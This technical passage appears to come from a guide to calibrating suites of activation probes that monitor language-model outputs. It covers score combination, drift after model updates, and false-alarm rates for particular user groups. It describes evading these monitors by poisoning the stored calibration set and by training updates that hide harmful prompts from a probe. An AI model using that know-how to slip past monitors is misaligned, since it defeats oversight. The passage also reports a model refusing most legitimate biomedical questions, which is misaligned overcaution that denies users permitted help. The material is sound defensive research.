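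An operator can keep such a suite within its false-alarm limit through joint calibration, as with any other suite. GAVEL can give each rule a score equal to the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities. A rule that needs two concepts scores 0.9 if both have a probability of 0.9, but only 0.09 if one drops to 0.01. Joint calibration can then set one cut-off across the nine rules. For every alarm, the system can still show the operator which concepts it found and where in the text.

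### Merging the scores

A response might raise many probes slightly without setting off any of them. A combined score can detect this. The simplest is a sum of the probes' scores on a common scale, with weights if some probes deserve more trust. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

If the probes are independent, F averages 2K on benign responses. For 20 probes, it averages 40 and exceeds 73.4 on 0.1% of benign responses. Twenty p-values of 16% are enough to reach that limit, although none would be remarkable alone. But if only one probe gives a strong result and the other 19 give average ones, that probe needs a p-value of about 1 in 50 million to reach the limit.

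The Cauchy combination test is a compromise. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, average a different function of the p-values:

T = [tan((0.5 − p₁)π) + … + tan((0.5 − p_K)π)] / K

A small p-value p contributes a term of about 1/(πp), so one tiny p-value can dominate the average. Liu and Xie prove that correlation between normally distributed scores hardly affects how often T reaches very high values. An operator can therefore convert T into a p-value with a simple formula, without measuring the correlations.

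Higher criticism tests whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. For each p-value, it counts how many are at least as small, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation of that count. The score is the largest of these results.

The next table shows how small the p-values must be to raise an alarm at the 0.1% budget. Each column assumes that a certain number of the 20 probes share the same low p-value and the rest give average results.

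| Method | One probe | Two probes | Five probes | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Cauchy | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| Higher criticism | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 2% |
| Fisher | 0.000002% | 0.009% | 1.3% | 16% |

At such a strict budget, the Cauchy test is nearly the same as using the smallest p-value. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (Gui, Jiang and Wang, 2023) proves that the test becomes equivalent to the Bonferroni correction as the allowed error rate approaches zero, provided that each pair of scores is jointly normal and not perfectly correlated. In the paper's simulations, the Cauchy test kept an advantage over Bonferroni when scores tended to reach their extremes together, but joint calibration already recovers budget in that situation.

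Another weakness of the Cauchy test is that a p-value close to 100% contributes a large negative term, so an unusually low score on one probe can cancel a high score on another. Suppose the malware probe has a p-value of 0.004%, which would normally be enough for an alarm. If the lying probe has a p-value of 99.99%, the total falls below the limit and there is no alarm. This will be rare, and Gui and colleagues propose a version that limits the negative terms. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) also notes that the test may lose power when some p-values are small and others are large.

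### When a combined score catches more

Statisticians have long known that summing results across tests works well when many tests have weak effects, while using the smallest p-value works well when a few have a strong effect. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) derives this result for counts of rare events. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) compared 11 methods in simulations and found that variants of Fisher's method generally beat the smallest p-value, the Cauchy test and higher criticism, except when signals were both weak and rare, such as one real signal among ten tests. A probe suite with one probe per misbehaviour is usually closer to that exception.

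The table compares detection rates in the running example, with independent probes and a 0.1% any-alarm rate.

| Effect of the misbehaviour on the scores | Smallest p-value | At least two probes fire | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one probe by 3 | 19% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Raises three probes by 3 | 46% | 61% | 14% |
| Raises five probes by 3 | 64% | 89% | 60% |
| Raises all 20 probes by 1 | 4% | 14% | 92% |

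The 92% detection rate in the last row depends heavily on the probes being independent. If every pair of probes has a correlation of 0.5, benign responses also tend to raise or lower all the scores together, so the sum varies much more. The operator then needs a higher cut-off, and the detection rate falls to 4%. An operator should measure the benefit of a sum on real traffic before relying on it.

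Correlation also makes F reach high values more often than the usual formula for Fisher's method predicts. The operator can avoid this error by setting the cut-off from the combined scores of benign responses, as in joint calibration.

An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can use both kinds of score and split the false-alarm budget equally between them. With independent probes, the detection rate falls from 19% to about 15% for misbehaviour that raises one probe by 3, and from 92% to 88% for misbehaviour that raises all 20 by 1. These drops are small compared with the loss from choosing the wrong method.

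A combined score makes alarms harder to explain. With the smallest p-value, the operator can name the probe that caused the alarm. With Fisher's method, the alarm may come from 20 p-values of 16%, and 97% of benign responses have at least one p-value that low. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of the largest contributions. Such alarms are better used to trigger a second check that reads the whole response than to block a user who will want a reason.

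### Choosing an option

The best choice depends on how the misbehaviour shows up in the scores and on what the alarm does.

| Misbehaviour | Response to an alarm | Suitable option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text, but only one probe detects it | Block or human review | Cascade with a language model | The model has to read many benign responses |
| Hidden from anyone who reads only the text | Investigation by specialists | Smallest p-value with joint calibration | Strict thresholds miss most cases |
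| Made up of parts that are harmless alone | Block with a stated reason | Rules over concepts | The rules' false alarms add up |
| Strong signs in three or more probes | Human review | Agreement between probes | Misses what only one probe detects |
| Weak signs in many nearly independent probes | Second check | Sum of scores or Fisher's method | Hard to explain, and correlation can ruin it |

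## Keeping the false-alarm rate steady after launch

A suite can meet its alarm budget at launch and exceed it later, even if nobody changes a threshold. The developer may update the model, users may start asking for different things, or the team may add probes. Model updates are especially risky because all the probes read the same model's activations, so one update can shift every probe's scores at once.

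### What a model update does to a fixed threshold

When the model changes, the same text produces slightly different activations, so the same probe gives it a different score. Suppose an update raises every score by the same amount. The responses keep the same ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but more benign responses score above the threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then swapped in an updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, and ran two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

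The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed more. The table shows six of the 18 cells.

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
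| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 times | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 times | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over many random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the first is 17 rather than 15. In the last row, false alarms almost disappeared, but detection also halved. An operator who watched only for too many alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement.

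Eight of the ten large rises came from the nine cells in the first phase of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. Most of the second phase started from chat models, as a deployed service would, and only three of its nine cells changed by a factor of two or more. The two phases also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Small updates can still push the false-positive rate off target. In a separate test, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data moved it much further than 25 steps on general instructions did.

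Shire and Kim studied one probe at a time, so their results can't show whether the probes in a suite change together. The closest evidence is in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which tested four kinds of probe on 12 kinds of update. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision rarely hurt the probes, but fine-tuning often did. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes that predict refusals. One update can therefore affect some probes much more than others. Duan did not measure false-positive rates at fixed thresholds, which can change even without such a fall in AUROC.

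Suppose an update raises the false-positive rate of each of the 20 probes in the running example fifteenfold, as the worst update did for Shire and Kim's probe. The 1,000 false alarms a day would then become about 15,000.

False alarms could increase even more in the example, because its thresholds are far stricter than 1%. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 1% to 15% takes a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. At the example's threshold of 3.89, the same shift would raise each probe's false-alarm rate from 0.005% to 0.47%, and the suite would produce about 90,000 false alarms a day. If the scores of real targets shifted as well, the suite would flag about 7 of the 10 real cases a day instead of 2. But reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen alarms a day would see a real case about once every two weeks.

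Real scores may not follow these curves, but Shire and Kim's results show a similar pattern. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, their worst update raised the rate only about fivefold.

### Checking an update and re-setting the thresholds

A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update will miss most of this damage. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 tests at different layers of the first phase's models. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 1.9% of the tests in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that needs no labelled misbehaviour flagged 91.8% of those tests and cleared 89.8% of the rest.

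The second check passes stored benign prompts through the old and new models and compares the mean m and standard deviation s of their scores. If T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z, then

estimated change in false-positive rate = [1 − Φ((T − m₁)/s₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − m₀)/s₀)]

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose an update moves a probe's mean benign score from 0 to 0.3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.05. The formula gives a 2.7-fold rise at a threshold of 2.33 and a sixfold rise at 3.89.

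Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold worked about as well, flagging 93.6% of the damaged tests and clearing 88.6% of the rest. A general test for any change in the score distribution flagged 96.6% but cleared only 54.3%, so it would have raised a warning for nearly half of the updates that did no damage.

In the running example, a stored set of 100,000 benign responses should produce about 100 alarms for the suite but only 5 per probe. The operator can check the suite's false-alarm rate by counting its alarms, but 5 alarms are too few to give a reliable rate for a single probe. There, the formula is a useful early warning because it uses all the scores. However, it assumes a normal tail, and Shire and Kim did not test it at thresholds this strict.

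If the rate has moved, the operator can set new thresholds. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts in the nine cells of the first phase, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Detection stayed about the same or improved in most cells, but on one of the two datasets, the Mistral probe caught 71% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% with the new thresholds.

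For a whole suite, the routine after each model change would be:

1. Have the new model answer the stored benign prompts, and score its responses with every probe.
2. Compare the any-alarm rate and each probe's false alarms with the figures for the old model.
3. Re-set the thresholds by joint calibration on the new scores.
4. Measure the any-alarm rate again on benign responses that played no part in step 3.
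5. Score stored examples of each misbehaviour to see how many the new thresholds catch.

After an update, the operator needs to repeat joint calibration rather than just return each probe to its old false-positive rate, because the update can also change how much the probes overlap. With a correlation of 0.9, joint calibration allows each of the 20 probes a false-positive rate of 0.018%. If an update made the probes independent, those rates would produce an any-alarm rate of 0.36%, or 3,600 false alarms a day.

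Other systems may also depend on the scores, for example to block above one value and log above another. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, keeps such settings valid by refitting a conversion from raw scores to a fixed scale at every release. On that scale, 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. In a test on credit card fraud, the actual rates were 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The conversion puts all the probes on one scale, but the suite still needs a joint cut-off because the conversion doesn't account for overlap between probes. The method also needs a lot of data, since by Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring a rate of 0.005% to within 25% of its value takes 1.28 million benign responses.

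Frequent updates also weaken the certificates described earlier. Gao notes that the guarantee for a certified threshold does not cover a series of redeployments. If an operator certifies a new threshold every month with 95% confidence, using a separate calibration set each time, the chance that at least one of the 12 is too loose could be as high as 46%. To be 95% sure of all 12, the operator would need about 5,500 benign responses each time instead of 3,000.

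### Protecting the stored responses

Anyone who can add to the stored benign set can weaken the suite the next time its thresholds are re-set. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of their 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. Those ten used up the 1% false-alarm allowance, so the new threshold was above every benign prompt's score. The probe then caught 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% after a clean re-set.

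A stricter budget makes this attack easier. With an any-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs only 100 bad entries among 100,000. But the entries must score very high to work, so the review of top-scoring calibration responses described earlier should find them.

Setting thresholds on live traffic avoids the need for a stored set, but the thresholds then shift when the share of harmful prompts changes. Shire and Kim tried keeping the share of live traffic above the threshold the same before and after an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update, detection fell to between 21% and 32% because the additional harmful prompts raised the threshold.

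An attacker who controls the update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUROC rule or the check on benign scores. A test on 47 to 99 stored harmful prompts per category did reveal the loss, so step 5 of the routine is worth keeping. However, they designed that test after seeing the attack and did not try an attack meant to evade it.

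### Watching the daily counts

Between updates, the operator can track the daily number of alarms from each probe and from the whole suite. If alarms are independent, a daily count with an average of N has a standard deviation of about √N. In the running example, counts should fall outside the ranges in the table on only about 1% of days.

| | Average alarms per day | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
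| Whole suite | 1,000 | 919 to 1,081 |
| One probe | 50 | 32 to 68 |

An 8% change in the suite's count therefore stands out, but a single probe's count has to change by more than a third to be noticeable. Testing every probe daily also brings back the multiple comparisons problem. Twenty tests a day make 7,300 a year, and at the 1% level about 73 of them will give a false warning of drift.

The operator can divide the 1% among the 20 probes and investigate only when a probe's daily count is more than 25 away from 50. This reduces false warnings to about four a year, but it can miss a probe whose rate has risen by less than half. Weekly totals are more sensitive, since with 350 alarms expected a week, an equally strict test would detect a change of about 19%.

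In practice, alarms often come in bursts, such as when one user sends hundreds of similar requests. If they came in groups of ten, the normal ranges would be about three times as wide. The operator should therefore base the ranges on several weeks of ordinary traffic. Leong found that a drift test on safety classifier scores gave 5.4 times as many false warnings on mixed production traffic unless its threshold had been set on similar traffic. The same increase would turn 73 false warnings a year into nearly 400.

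When an alarm count changes, rerunning the stored benign prompts can help find the cause. If they also set off more alarms than before, the model or the probes have changed. If they don't, the traffic has changed, either because users are sending new kinds of harmless request or because there is more real misbehaviour. Reviewers can tell these two causes apart by reading a random sample of the new alarms. Resetting the thresholds before this review could hide an attack.

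The stored set also goes out of date as traffic changes. An operator can keep one part fixed for comparing models and regularly replace the rest with recent traffic for setting thresholds.

### Adding and retiring probes

Teams can gradually exceed the budget by adding probes. If each new probe has the usual false-positive rate of 0.005%, adding five to the example's 20 independent probes raises daily false alarms from 1,000 to about 1,250.

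An operator can measure how many false alarms a new probe would add by running it on live traffic for a while without acting on its alarms, and counting the benign responses that only it flags. Suppose it flags 200 benign responses a day, and other probes already flag 150 of them. Adding it would cause 50 more false alarms a day, so the other probes' thresholds would have to become stricter to keep the total steady. Some of the 150 shared responses might then no longer set off the other probes, leaving the new probe as the only one that flags them. Calibrating all the probes together, including the new one, accounts for this.

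In the running example, adding a 21st probe of the same quality lowers the detection rate of each existing probe by about 0.3 percentage points, or 6 points summed across all 20. The new probe catches about 18% of its own targets, so it is worth adding if its target is at least a third as important as each of the other targets, counting both frequency and harm.

After retiring a probe, the operator should recalibrate the suite so that the other probes can use any false-alarm budget this frees. It is harder to tell which real cases only that probe catches, and a short record gives little evidence. If the 10 real cases a day are spread evenly over the 20 misbehaviours, each probe catches one of its targets about every 11 days. A working probe would then have about a 6% chance of catching nothing for a month. Testing the probe on stored examples of the misbehaviour is quicker.

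### Groups that get more false alarms

A suite's overall false-alarm rate can stay at 0.1% while some groups of users get far more false alarms than others. With strict thresholds, small differences in scores between groups lead to larger relative differences in false-alarm rates. Suppose one group's harmless responses score 1 standard deviation higher than average on one probe. At the example's threshold, that probe would flag 0.19% of them, nearly 40 times its usual rate.

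A probe's average false-alarm rate can conceal much higher rates on some kinds of prompts. Two linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens. Both flagged about 1% of ordinary coding prompts, but on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, one flagged 8% and the other 75%. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

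Fable 5's biomedical users had a similar problem, which could not be seen in the launch average of under 5% of sessions from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that the model refused 17% of questions from a medical licensing exam and 99% of questions in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost no questions in either test. On the exam, 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from the part on basic science. The paper's totals imply that Fable 5 refused nothing in two sets of questions about radiology images, so even medicine is too broad a category to monitor as a single group. The researchers did not establish which safeguard caused the refusals, and they tested the model before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier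 in August.

Language can make a large difference too. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe for harmful prompts in English and tested it on machine translations. When the harmless prompts were plainly harmless, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. When they resembled harmful prompts, the AUROC was 0.997 in English, 0.931 in Hindi, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms speakers of each language would get, since a probe that ranks prompts badly may flag too many or too few. But a separate threshold for Amharic would not solve the problem, because at an AUROC that close to 0.5, a threshold that left most harmless prompts unflagged would probably miss most harmful ones.

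Dialect affects how often some other safety filters raise false alarms. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image-generator safeguards that are not activation probes. One of them, PromptGuard, blocked 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in standard English. Another, SLD, blocked under 1% in both dialects, so such a gap is avoidable.

An operator can respond by limiting the false-alarm rate of the worst-affected group, or by giving each group its own false-alarm budget. Gao describes both options but did not have enough data in several groups to use either. Certifying a 0.1% rate for all traffic takes about 3,000 benign responses. Certifying it for ten languages, with 95% confidence that all ten results hold, takes about 5,300 in each language, or 53,000 in total. If the operator also splits each language into ten fields of work, the total rises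 to about 760,000, or 7,600 per group. A group that accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the example's responses would need 76 days to produce that many.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can also reduce detection where it matters most. For the group whose harmless responses score 1 standard deviation higher, the probe's threshold would have to rise from 3.89 to 4.89 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.005%. If real misbehaviour in that group scored no higher than elsewhere, the probe would then catch 3% of it instead of 19%. For a group such as security engineers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse, improving the second check on flagged responses may therefore work better than raising the threshold.
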